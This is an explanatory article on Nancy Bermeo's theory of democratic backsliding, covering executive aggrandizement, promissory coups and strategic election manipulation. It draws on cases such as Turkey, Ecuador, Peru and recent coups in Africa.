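# Nancy Bermeo's concept of executive aggrandizement and the decline of open coups

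## What did Bermeo argue, and what are her six kinds of democratic backsliding?

Executive aggrandizement is the process by which an elected leader uses legal means to weaken, one at a time, the institutions that can block, expose or remove that leader. The usual targets are courts, legislatures, news media and election commissions. Nancy Bermeo gave the process this name in a January 2016 *Journal of Democracy* article that treats it as one of six kinds of democratic backsliding. She argued more broadly that since the Cold War, open-ended military coups, sudden seizures of power by presidents and crude ballot fraud had all become rarer, while soldiers and politicians turned to methods they could present as democratic.

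Bermeo is a political scientist who studies regime change. She taught at Princeton before taking a chair at Oxford in 2007, according to Nuffield College's *Nancy Bermeo*. Her prize-winning 2003 book, *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times*, examined the role citizens play when democracies break down.

### What counts as backsliding

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) observed that scholars had written at length about why democracies break down, looking mostly at economic and institutional conditions. They had seldom compared the concrete acts that turn one kind of regime into another, or who commits them. Bermeo thought studying these acts might also be more practical, since outsiders can sometimes influence a politician's choice quickly but can rarely change a country's level of income as fast.

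"Backsliding" was already a common word for such acts, but few writers had defined it. Bermeo uses it for the state-led weakening or elimination of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. Those responsible may be monarchs, presidents or army officers, so long as they act from within the state. By institutions she means concrete ones, such as legislatures, legal and electoral systems, militaries and parties. Bermeo (2022) spelled this out in *Questioning Backsliding*, a reply to the political scientists Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao, who had also counted the erosion of norms as backsliding. She sees weakening norms as a precondition, because formal institutions become hollow when the norms behind them have already weakened.

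The country also has to be a democracy beforehand. For her counts of coups, Bermeo required a score of +6 or higher on Polity IV, a dataset that grades regimes from −10 to +10. She did not class Egypt's regime as democratic, so the 2013 coup there falls outside her category, even though soldiers removed a freely elected president.

Backsliding in Bermeo's sense need not end in dictatorship. When leaders change many institutions quickly and radically, democracy breaks down and a clearly authoritarian regime follows. Gradual changes to a few institutions are more likely to produce a hybrid regime, which still holds elections but whose status as a democracy is disputed. Bermeo regarded this ambiguity as a danger in itself because it makes it harder for people to defend democracy.

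### Six kinds in three pairs

Three of Bermeo's six kinds were waning by 2016, in her account, and each has a counterpart that had persisted or spread.

| Aim | Kind | Who acts | How fast | Open lawbreaking? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oust the government | Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other state elites | At once | Yes | Chile, 1973 |
| Oust the government | Promissory coup | Soldiers or other state elites, often with civilian support | At once | Yes, though the plotters claim to defend democratic legality | Honduras, 2009 |
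| Free the leader from checks | Executive coup, or self-coup | A freely elected leader | At once | Yes: the leader suspends the constitution | Peru, 1992 |
| Free the leader from checks | Executive aggrandizement | A freely elected leader, often through a friendly legislature or court | Step by step | No | Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan |
| Win an election unfairly | Election-day fraud | Incumbents and officials who control voting and counting | On polling day and during the count | Yes | Armenia, 2003 |
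| Win an election unfairly | Strategic election manipulation | Incumbents | Mostly long before polling day | Rarely | Armenia, 2007 |

The contrast is weaker for coups than for the other two pairs. A promissory coup is as illegal as an open-ended one and differs only in what the plotters say they will do next, whereas leaders who practise aggrandizement or strategic manipulation mostly stay within the law. The kinds also overlap. Bermeo notes that leaders often combine aggrandizement with strategic manipulation, and a law that lets a president pack the election commission would count as both.

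### Aggrandizement and the self-coup

Elected leaders change the institutions around them in both executive coups and executive aggrandizement, and Bermeo distinguishes the two by procedure. In executive aggrandizement, the change either goes to some sort of vote or comes by legal decree from a freely elected official. The vote may be a referendum, a decision of an elected constitutional assembly, or a bill in a legislature where the leader's supporters hold a majority. In each case, the leader can present the result as a democratic mandate. Bermeo adds that aggrandizement differs from every kind of coup in being slower and in leaving the executive in place, though the president also stays in place in a self-coup.

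Alberto Fujimori's seizure of power in Peru fails the test. On 5 April 1992, less than two years after winning the presidency in a run-off, he suspended the constitution and dissolved Congress with the army's backing. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights described the measures in *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*. The decree law that dissolved Congress transferred its work to the government, which would legislate by further decrees. Fujimori ignored the constitution's procedure for dissolving the lower house and its ban on dissolving the Senate. Troops with tanks occupied the Palace of Justice. Within days the government had dismissed thirteen Supreme Court justices and the eight members of the constitutional tribunal. Later that month it removed 130 more people, including judges and prosecutors, and barred judges from using the usual constitutional remedy to have the measure annulled.

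Fujimori was also an elected official who governed by decree and offered the public a vote. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994) records that he announced at the outset that his constitutional reforms would eventually go to a plebiscite. In May, after the foreign ministers of the Organization of American States had called for a return to democratic order, he promised elections to a new constitutional congress. But the decrees that closed Congress violated the constitution in force, and he issued them before any vote. Erdoğan, by contrast, put some two dozen constitutional changes to a referendum in 2010.

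Bermeo's test for backsliding does not depend on motive. She accepts that people sometimes dismantle institutions in the hope of deepening democracy, and that some of the institutions they attack have poor democratic credentials. This makes the concept easier to apply, since nobody has to prove what a leader wants, but it also covers some changes that a reasonable democrat might support.

### Promissory coups and their aftermath

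In a promissory coup, the plotters describe the overthrow of an elected government as a defence of democracy and promise elections as soon as possible. Bermeo classified coups by what their leaders said in their formal statement after taking power, whether or not they meant it. She coded a coup as non-promissory if its leaders gave reasons for it or talked about law and order without mentioning a future regime, as in Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976, or if they proclaimed a revolutionary restructuring of society under army rule, as in Burma in 1962. Bermeo (2016) published the coding in *Supplemental Material for Nancy Bermeo, “On Democratic Backsliding”*.

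In the article, Bermeo reports that promissory coups rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterward. Their share rose mainly because other coups became rarer. The list behind these percentages contains 35 coups in democracies from 1958 to 2014. Promissory coups made up 8 of the 22 through 1989 and 11 of the 13 from 1990 on. (Bermeo's own summary gives 7 of 21 for the years before 1989, which makes little difference.) Promissory coups thus went from eight in 32 years to eleven in 25, while all other coups fell from fourteen to two. Had the number of promissory coups stayed at eight, their share would still have risen to 80 percent.

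The promissory coup's share of all coups rose mostly because open-ended coups nearly disappeared. There were also many more democracies to overthrow after 1990, so the risk of a promissory coup to any one of them may not have grown. Bermeo's article calls the promissory coup a "persistent" variety of backsliding, while the journal's abstract of *On Democratic Backsliding* lists it among those that are increasing. The counts support "persistent" better.

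Bermeo argues that plotters who still stage coups promise elections to avoid or soften foreign sanctions. Foreign governments now tend to suspend aid when someone illegally removes an elected government, and she cites strong evidence that these sanctions have reduced the number of coups.

Few coup leaders kept their promise of an election in any useful sense. Bermeo followed twelve successful promissory coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012, including Fiji's coup of 2000, which she also codes as non-promissory. In Haiti, the officers who overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991 never held the election, and Aristide returned only with an international intervention in 1994. Elections followed all the other coups, but the wait ranged from five months in Honduras to more than six years in Gambia, in Pakistan, and in Fiji after its 2006 coup.

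Coup-makers or candidates they favoured won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers found acceptable. Yahya Jammeh, who had led Gambia's 1994 coup, staged sham elections in 1996 and 1997, then won a vote in 2001 that observers judged free and fair. In Fiji, Frank Bainimarama ruled by decree for more than seven years before his party won 59 percent of the vote in 2014. Opponents of the coup won in Lesotho, Niger, Pakistan, Thailand and Guinea-Bissau, but political and civil rights later improved substantially only in Lesotho. Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries on both, moved Lesotho from Partly Free to Free. In Thailand, the military let allies of the prime minister it had ousted return to office, then seized power again in 2014 and promised no elections.

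These twelve cases are strong evidence against the plotters' claim that a short interruption will produce a better democracy. They cannot show how the countries would have done without a coup, since most were already in trouble.

Bermeo did not judge Fiji's new government, because in early 2016 it was too soon to do so. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) now rates Fiji as Free, and attributes the upgrade to several years spent reversing the institutional damage of the 2006 coup, including a peaceful change of government after the 2022 elections. Fiji's recovery from the coup took nearly two decades and hardly fulfils the coup leaders' promise. Two other countries among the twelve suffered setbacks in 2025. Military officers ousted Madagascar's elected government, and a coup in Guinea-Bissau disrupted the general elections, with armed men destroying ballots at the election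 commission.

### Strategic election manipulation

Ballot-stuffing and false counts happen on polling day or just after it. Strategic manipulation mostly happens earlier, and the incumbent arranges it so that the election itself does not look fraudulent. Bermeo lists the tools:

- limiting the opposition's access to the media
- spending government money on the incumbent's campaign
- keeping opposition candidates off the ballot
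- obstructing voter registration
- packing electoral commissions
- rewriting electoral rules in the incumbent's favour
- harassing opponents

Election manipulation in Armenia changed between 2003 and 2007, however democratic one thinks the country was to begin with. The Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012), an account of research by the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno, describes how reports of fraudulent voting and counting in 2003 drew condemnation from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. Before the 2007 parliamentary elections, the president and his allies instead fostered biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them. Pro-government forces won, and the monitors gave the election a passing grade.

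Several scholars think international monitoring encouraged this shift. Susan Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) gives the fullest version of the argument. Once honest governments routinely invite foreign observers, a leader who refuses them effectively admits to cheating and may lose aid as a result. So dishonest leaders also invite observers, and then have to cheat while the observers are present.

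Observers can detect cheating most easily on polling day. One of their most effective techniques is the quick count, in which they record the results at a random sample of polling stations and estimate the national total before officials announce it. Observers used this method in the Philippines in 1986 to help show that Ferdinand Marcos had lost. The further a leader moves the cheating from the casting and counting of votes, the harder it is for observers to detect it and show that it made a significant difference. Some of it looks like ordinary politics, and Hyde and a coauthor found that governments often try to buy popularity before an election with tax cuts and lavish spending, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Double-teaming the election cheats*.

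Since the early 1990s, monitors have adapted by stationing long-term observers around a country months before the vote, and some now also track media coverage and audit voter rolls. Hyde calls the result an arms race. She says observers affect the form of manipulation but do not cause it. She concedes that this part of her theory is hard to test with numbers, so she relies largely on cases and observer reports.

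Simpser and Donno studied 944 elections between 1990 and 2007 and found that high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. The Wilson Quarterly describes the finding as a correlation, and it may partly reflect where serious monitors choose to go. But if monitoring leads a leader to bully the press instead of stuffing ballot boxes, the damage outlasts the election.

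Bermeo argues that the international money and prestige attached to clean elections forced cheating to become subtler, though she leaves open how much of the change is due to monitoring. Her evidence that strategic manipulation has risen covers only two of the tools she lists, harassment of the opposition and disqualification of its leader, and only in elections that Western monitors attended (Bermeo 2016, *Supplemental Material*). Judith Kelley, another scholar of election monitoring, rejects the idea that observers merely push cheating from one stage to another. But she agrees with the others that most election-related backsliding now takes place before polling day, which is all that Bermeo's category requires.

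## How does an elected leader dismantle checks by legal means, and why is it hard to stop?

Executive aggrandizement usually begins with an election victory that nobody seriously disputes. In Bermeo's main example, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won Turkey's 2002 national election by a wide margin, then raised its share of the vote in 2007 and again in 2011.

### Turkey: parliament, press and courts

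Parliament was the first check to weaken, because the AKP's majority could pass whatever the government wanted. It passed more than 500 laws in Erdoğan's first two years in office. Governing with a disciplined majority is normal in a parliamentary system, and the party had campaigned on the rule of law, freedom for civil society and European Union membership. Erdoğan's early reforms won wide praise abroad (Carrier and Carothers 2025, *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*).

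The government next restricted the press. According to Bermeo, a 2004 revision of the penal code let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing any subject that state authorities considered controversial. Later defamation laws let Erdoğan pursue critics personally, and other laws made it easier to block websites and let the broadcasting regulator ban coverage of particular issues. Many news outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, so their owners had reason to keep reporters quiet. During the 2013 Gezi Park protests against the government, more than eighty journalists lost their jobs. Laws passed by an elected parliament, on matters every democracy regulates in some way, thus took away much of the press's power to expose the government.

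In 2010 Erdoğan, then prime minister, put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. According to Somer and McCoy's *Alarm or Caution?* (2026), most were uncontroversial democratic reforms, such as collective bargaining for civil servants. Several others, however, made it possible to fill the judiciary with loyalists. The president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court, and Erdoğan became president in 2014. Of all the steps, this one had the best democratic justification, because voters had approved it directly and the AKP could present it as part of a struggle against the "deep state", an unelected establishment of officers and officials whose own democratic record was poor.

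A 2014 law extended the government's control to ordinary judges. It let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees the judiciary and control the board that inspects and disciplines judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts, a figure Bermeo takes from an unpublished manuscript by the political scientist Yeşim Arat. Another law allowed the intelligence agency to collect documents and data from any organization in the country without a court's permission or review. This time there was no referendum, so the government could justify the laws only by its parliamentary majority and the idea that elected politicians, rather than judges, should have the last word.

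After a failed military coup in 2016, the government jailed Selahattin Demirtaş, an opposition presidential candidate. A second referendum, in 2017, abolished the office of prime minister and let the president choose senior officials without parliament's oversight. Opposition parties still did well in the local elections of 2019 and 2024, but in 2025 the authorities imprisoned Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. Carrier and Carothers think such imprisonments are pushing Turkey towards full authoritarianism.

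### Ecuador: voters against the legislature

Rafael Correa, who became president of Ecuador in 2007, had no friendly majority in Congress. He asked voters to approve an elected assembly that would write a new constitution, and 82 percent of them did. His allies controlled the assembly, which sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. At least in the short run, this damaged the legislature about as much as Fujimori's self-coup had damaged Peru's. Bermeo counts the move as executive aggrandizement because Ecuadorians had voted for the assembly that made it.

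In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved Ecuador's new constitution. President Rafael Correa then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. Journalists became legally liable for information that officials did not consider true, verified, timely and in context, and the state could dissolve a citizens' organization for disturbing the public peace. Poverty and inequality meanwhile fell at an unprecedented rate. In the 2013 legislative election, the second-largest party won less than 9 percent of the seats and Correa's party won 73 percent. This was more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, so nobody could stop his party from abolishing presidential term limits in December 2015.

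By then, after mass protests and defeats in local elections, Correa had announced that he would not run in 2017. In February 2018, under his successor Lenín Moreno, Ecuadorians restored the term limit by referendum, the same method Correa had used at the start.

Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, treat these as separate routes to aggrandizement. They place Turkey under "legislative capture", in which a leader with a disciplined party uses parliament to weaken the other checks on power. Correa's first move fits their "plebiscitary override", in which a leader, usually one without such a party, bypasses the legislature by appealing to voters. The route affects what opponents can do. A leader who rules through a captured parliament needs elections to keep looking meaningful, and opponents can still win some of them,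 particularly in cities.

### Why opposition comes late and divided

Bermeo gives several reasons why people seldom stop the process in time. Most steps look technical, and few citizens will protest about district boundaries or the membership of an electoral commission. An attack on the courts or the press is easier to recognize, but judges and journalists are the first to protest, and the government can dismiss them as special interests or relics of a discredited old order. Civic groups with foreign funding can be accused of serving foreign powers. No single event is shocking enough to make everyone protest at once. Aggrandizement also tends to happen where a majority already supports the leader and opposition parties have discredited themselves. Foreign governments hesitate too, because objecting to a law passed by an elected parliament looks like an attack on the country's sovereignty.

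Turkey's 2010 referendum split people who all wanted more democracy. Some judged the amendments one at a time, found more good than bad, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Others considered the package together with the AKP's partisan appointments and divisive speeches, and warned of irreversible damage. Somer and McCoy describe a third group who shared these suspicions but voted yes anyway, hoping that a yes result would keep the government moderate.

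Raising the alarm early can also backfire. Opponents of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela tried a coup, a general strike and mass protests in 2002 and 2003, then boycotted the legislative elections of 2005. These tactics confused their own voters and helped Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court. Turkey's opposition kept contesting elections and mostly avoided drastic measures. Somer and McCoy think this may have slowed the erosion but did not stop it.

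The United States has had a milder version of the same dispute. In March 2025 the Democratic leader in the Senate helped Republicans avoid a government shutdown, which angered many in his party who wanted to resist President Donald Trump. By late January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis, the Democrats were united in threatening a partial shutdown. This fits Bermeo's point that gradual aggrandizement often lacks a spark to set off resistance, since Democrats had spent a year divided over a series of administrative measures and came together quickly after the killings.

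Recovery is rare once erosion is under way. Somer and McCoy count 25 countries that have backslid since 1990. By April 2026, four had returned to their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had stayed there for more than five years. Even when democracy survives, the opposition may have contributed less than one would hope. The paired case studies in *Democracy in Trouble* suggest that democracies survived where the leader made serious mistakes, such as major policy blunders, and broke down where the leader did not.

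### Do leaders choose this route rationally?

Bermeo describes aggrandizement as a rational response to incentives, some of which democracy promoters created. Coup sanctions and election monitoring made legal methods relatively attractive, and other well-meant reforms gave leaders new reasons to seek control. A free and commercially competitive press scrutinized them more closely. Stronger legislatures made a majority more valuable, and the crowds that brought down dictators in the 1980s and 1990s gave later governments reason to fear mass protest.

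Domestic history also matters. Each of Correa's three elected predecessors had lost office early, under pressure from hostile media, street protests and the decisions of legislators and judges. Correa then restricted the media, civic groups and the legislature. Bermeo thinks leaders in this position often act defensively, to prevent a repeat of past attacks.

The argument explains Correa's choice of targets well. It is less convincing on why aggrandizement replaced coups, because different people carry them out. Sanctions that deter an army officer from staging a coup do not explain why a president rewrites the constitution. Substitution is more plausible for self-coups, because the same elected leader could choose either method. Fewer coups may also leave elected leaders in office longer, giving them more time to weaken the checks on their power.

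### Polarization and control of the legislature

The political scientists Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, offer a fuller causal account, based on sixteen countries. In their account, backsliding starts with polarization, meaning that people divide over identity as well as policy. Voters abandon the centre and become more willing to support a leader who treats opponents as illegitimate. Such a leader can do some damage alone, but needs a compliant legislature to rewrite the laws on courts, approve loyal appointees and restrict the press. Haggard and Kaufman conclude that control of the legislature is not sufficient for backsliding but appears necessary.

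Each small step that succeeds gives the leader more power for the next one, and legally ambiguous steps leave the public unsure whether anything serious is happening. In their 2021 article *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman add that incremental abuses divide the opposition, as they did in Turkey.

All sixteen countries experienced backsliding, so the cases can show that the leader usually controlled the legislature, but not how often leaders with that control leave the courts and press alone. Ecuador also complicates the sequence, because Correa did not control Congress when he began and gained a friendly legislature through his first big step.

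### What formal models add

Political scientists have also built mathematical models of the choices that leaders, voters and rival politicians face. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews them. In one model, by Milan Svolik, voters value fair elections, but some care more about policy. The further apart the parties are, the more unfairness these voters will tolerate to keep the other side out.

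Voters may also be unable to tell what they are supporting. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, imagine a leader who is either an ideologue, wanting new powers only to change policy, or a closet autocrat, who also wants them for their own sake. In the simplified version that Grillo and colleagues present, the leader proposes an institutional reform of size ρ, between 0 and 1, and then moves policy as far as the reform allows. Voters want a policy change of size β and think the leader is a closet autocrat with probability α. If they keep the leader, they expect to lose (ρ − β)² + αρ². If they choose a challenger who changes nothing, they lose β². It follows that they will keep the leader as long as

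ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α).

Suppose voters want a change of 0.4 and think there is a one-in-five chance that the leader is an autocrat. They will accept any reform up to about 0.67. If they come to think the chance is three in five, the limit falls only to 0.5. An autocrat and an ideologue can both propose the largest reform voters will accept, and voters then cannot tell from the proposal which of them is in office. Voters who oppose authoritarianism can therefore enable it. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model's predictions. Turkey's "Insufficient but Yes" voters were in much the same position.

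Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, find that democracy is at risk when a leader is either very popular or very unpopular. Citizens may find a leader so appealing that they knowingly accept losing the power to remove that leader later. If citizens oppose the leader whatever happens, behaving well wins the leader no support, and weakening democracy becomes the only way to stay in office.

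Warnings from politicians are hard to trust, since the people who raise the alarm often want the leader's job. In a model by Michael Miller, citizens who are very ready to mobilize for democracy tempt the opposition to raise false alarms. The leader then expects to be accused either way and has less reason to refrain from backsliding. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo's study of a related problem with oversight bodies such as the press. Citizens who hear of a controversy still have to decide whether it amounts to backsliding.

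In a model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, legislators and judges let a leader's powers grow because they may want someone to use those powers in a future emergency. Once they have agreed to one expansion, blocking the next doesn't restore the original limits and only leaves the leader with the powers already gained, so each concession makes the next harder to refuse.

These models show that citizens can react late without being foolish or undemocratic, but most are arguments about what could happen. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested part of this explanation on 4,234 Americans. Respondents followed a hypothetical governor who shared their party and policy views, and they could vote to remove the governor in each round. They reacted later when the violations began mildly and grew worse than when they saw the same violations in the opposite order. An irregular order protected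 the governor about as well as a rising one. Most respondents eventually voted for removal, which is encouraging, but they learned of every violation and could vote fairly in every round. A real leader who has already weakened the press and the election commission can take away both advantages.

### Must aggrandizement be slow?

Bermeo describes aggrandizement as slower than a coup, but it can still happen quickly. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won 68 percent of parliamentary seats in 2010. By the end of that year it had filled key agencies with loyalists, reduced the Constitutional Court's powers and imposed new restrictions on the media. Poland's Law and Justice party moved against the constitutional tribunal, public broadcasters and civil service within a year of taking power in 2015.

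Carrier and Carothers compared the first seven months of Trump's second term with backsliding in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. They found that Trump moved faster than even the Polish and Hungarian governments. They also found that he acted simultaneously against independent officials inside the executive branch, Congress, the courts, universities, law firms and the media, while other leaders had mostly taken on one institution at a time.

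But the erosion was less severe than in most of the other countries. Trump relied on executive orders, emergency powers, dismissals and threats to funding, and had not changed the constitution or restructured the courts. A later government could reverse such measures more easily than it could undo a new constitution.

Carrier and Carothers acknowledge that their seven countries do not represent every case, and that leaders elsewhere often became more repressive later in their rule. They also compare speed by describing events rather than using a common measure, and their comparison cannot show how the rest of the term would go.

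Speed alone does not take the American case outside Bermeo's concept, although "one by one" describes it poorly. Legality is a bigger difficulty, because Bermeo's definition requires a vote or a legal decree, and an order that a court has struck down is neither. By July 2025 the administration had been accused of defying judges in a third of the more than 160 lawsuits that had produced a substantive ruling. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had found three violations of the law against withholding money that Congress has appropriated. Carrier and Carothers use a looser definition that covers both lawful and unlawful acts: the steady accumulation of power by an elected leader at the expense of all major constraints. Recent writing may use the term in either sense.

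### Telling erosion from reform

Governments in healthy democracies often change election rules, media laws and the organization of courts, and Bermeo notes that a bad purpose behind such changes is hard to prove. She also concedes that some of the institutions targeted are themselves undemocratic, as in Turkey, where even critics of the AKP saw something democratizing in its challenge to the old military and civilian elites. People who defend an institution that shields corrupt politicians can also lose credibility.

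Riedl and colleagues suggest looking for laws that suppress rights, hide corruption, limit the opposition, or expand the leader's powers while shielding the leader from oversight. They also warn about omnibus bills, which mix harmless or popular changes with harmful ones. Turkey's package included both collective bargaining and control over judicial appointments, but only the second gave the government new power over people who might check it. Observers could have told the two apart in 2010 by asking who would gain power over whom, without having to guess Erdoğan's intentions.

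This test works less well when a government says it is protecting democracy from its enemies. Haggard and Kaufman point out that Czechoslovakia and Finland curbed extremist parties between the world wars, and that committed democrats can have good reasons to do so, but they found most such justifications disingenuous in the cases they studied. A similar problem arises when a new government removes judges whom an aggrandizing predecessor appointed. Removing them also weakens a sitting court, and whether it restores the court as a check or captures it depends on how independent the replacements are.

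### Does "backsliding" fit most troubled democracies?

Cianetti and Hanley (2021), in *The end of the backsliding paradigm*, object to treating every troubled democracy as a point on a line between democracy and autocracy. They draw on a 2002 essay in which Carothers criticized the opposite assumption, that every country leaving dictatorship was on its way to democracy. Their evidence comes from the eleven post-communist members of the European Union. Studies of democracy ratings identify at most four or five of these countries as backsliders, and only Hungary and Poland appear consistently.

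They argue that the Czech Republic and Slovakia were "careening", a term from the political scientist Dan Slater. Populists who claimed to speak for the majority and liberals who claimed to defend institutions took turns gaining the advantage, but neither was strong enough to keep it. In Bulgaria and Slovakia, business networks could gain influence over parties, courts and media without any one elected leader accumulating power. Estonia and Latvia scored well on democracy indices, but had achieved stability partly by excluding many Russian speakers from citizenship after independence.

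Later events in the Czech Republic support the idea of careening. Andrej Babiš, the populist prime minister whom Cianetti and Hanley discuss, lost power in 2021, and Somer and McCoy list the country among the four that recovered. But the 2025 election returned him to power.

Cianetti and Hanley accept that backsliding describes Hungary and Poland well, but they object to applying it everywhere. Their objection applies less to Bermeo's article than to much of the later work, because she found the general term too broad and divided backsliding into kinds. Riedl and colleagues have since added "elite collusion", in which oligarchs share and rotate power without necessarily strengthening the executive, and this covers cases like Bulgaria. Backsliding still does not describe Estonia and Latvia, because it means losing something a democracy once had, and their Russian-speaking minorities were left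 out from the start.

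## Have open coups really given way to gradual erosion?

Bermeo claimed that coups against democracies had become less common, that gradual erosion had become more common, and that the newer mix of the two does less harm than the old one. The first claim held up well until about 2020 but looks weaker now. The second is probably right, although her article never counted cases of aggrandizement. The evidence for the third is mixed. Many eroding democracies survive, but when one doesn't, the regime that replaces it can last a long time.

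### Coups against democracies

Bermeo calculated the share of democracies that faced a coup attempt from 1950 to 2014. The share matters because the number of democracies grew so much over the period. After 1995 the share reached a thirty-year low, and a slight rise towards the end of the 2000s left it well below its 1960s level. Successful coups fell almost to zero in the early 2000s, then rose slightly too. She suspected that Western governments were going easier on coup leaders whose help they wanted against terrorism.

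Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who keep a worldwide list of coups, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By their count, as reported in Axios' *Coups are making a comeback*, only one coup succeeded between 2015 and 2019, in Zimbabwe. Five succeeded in 2021, the most in any year since 1999. Soldiers then seized power twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, in Niger and Gabon in 2023, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. Powell told Axios that plotters had learned from the coups of 2021 that foreign governments are ineffectual and that people at home may tolerate a takeover. If he is right, the deterrent that Bermeo credited with reducing coups has weakened.

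Several of these coups overthrew governments that were not democratic. Mali's officers took power in 2020, then removed their own transitional government in 2021. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks thousands of experts to score countries, did not classify Gabon as a democracy before its coup, or Myanmar before the army took over in 2021. The coups in Burkina Faso and Niger more clearly ended democracies.

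In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and blamed him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani's junta for several hours in the capital. State media attributed the attack to "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Powell and Thyne have provisionally added it to their list of coup attempts. The attempt was not backsliding in Bermeo's sense, because Niger no longer had a democracy to weaken.

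The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that when juntas fail to defeat an insurgency, the soldiers who have to fight it become discontented. A coup against a democracy can therefore lead to further coups against the resulting junta. These later coups raise the worldwide total without putting any more democracies at risk.

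Nobody can simply extend Bermeo's series to check, because the Polity scores she used to identify democracies stop in 2018. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has a larger list of 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026 (472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies), but those totals combine democracies with every other kind of regime. The safest reading is that successful coups have clearly rebounded since 2020, while coups against democracies have gone from almost none to a handful, mostly in poor African countries with insurgencies.

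The new military rulers have also been slow to give up power. Tchiani became transitional president in 2025, which extends military rule until at least 2030, and his government dissolved all political parties. Burkina Faso's junta has postponed elections too. Some of these takeovers may count as promissory under Bermeo's coding, but in practice they look much like the open-ended coups she thought were disappearing.

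### Self-coups after 2016

Powell and Thyne's list leaves out self-coups because a president who shuts down parliament does not unseat the executive. Bermeo instead used a Center for Systemic Peace list of cases of "subversion by ruling executive." She found five in the 1990s: Peru in 1992, Armenia and Belarus in 1995, Zambia in 1996 and Haiti in 1999. From 2000 to 2013 she found only one in a democracy, in Niger. That is a real drop, but the numbers are so small that a few new cases could reverse it. A broader estimate, which includes failed attempts, puts the number of attempted self-coups in democracies at 38 between 1946 and the start of 2021, or about one every two years.

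At least three elected presidents have tried since her article appeared:

- In July 2021 Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister. He later dissolved parliament and put a new constitution to a referendum.
- In December 2022 Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. Congress removed him the same day, and police arrested him.
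- In December 2024 Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted the decree down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April.

Only Saied succeeded, and he had the army's backing. Peru's armed forces refused to support Castillo, and the troops in Seoul did not stop the vote. In her 2022 reply to Brownlee and Miao, Bermeo asked when armed forces defend democratic institutions and when they tolerate or support their destruction. These three cases suggest that the success of a self-coup still depends on what the armed forces do.

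Others have also tried to seize power openly. Part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow Erdoğan in July 2016 and failed overnight. In 2025 Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro received a 27-year sentence for plotting a coup to keep the winner of the 2022 election out of office (Kaufman 2025, *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*).

Open methods remain the fastest way to destroy a democracy. V-Dem's main index scores liberal democracy from 0 to 1 by combining the quality of elections with checks on the executive and the rule of law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists only six one-year falls on this index since 2000 that were larger than the American one in 2025. Five followed military coups, and the sixth was in Tunisia.

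### Has gradual erosion increased?

Bermeo's charts cover coups, fraud allegations, harassment and disqualification of opponents, and the regimes that follow a breakdown, but none of them measures how often aggrandizement occurs. Her evidence that it had become more common was a series of examples. Besides Turkey and Ecuador, she described Senegal, where President Abdoulaye Wade restricted protest, tampered with the electoral calendar and created an upper house dominated by his own appointees. In Ukraine, Viktor Yanukovych interfered with the courts and brought back an older constitution that let him hire and fire governors and ministers. These examples show that aggrandizement happens in very different countries, but they can't establish that it happens more often than it did in 1975.

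Her evidence on ballot fraud is better but limited. Between 1991 and 2012, Western monitors alleged vote fraud in a declining share of the elections they observed in democracies, and experienced observers reported the same impression. But allegations depend on what monitors see, and the last period on the chart covers only two years. More recent V-Dem data do not isolate polling-day fraud, but they show that election commissions lost autonomy in 28 countries between 2015 and 2025, which fits her account of manipulation shifting away from polling-day fraud.

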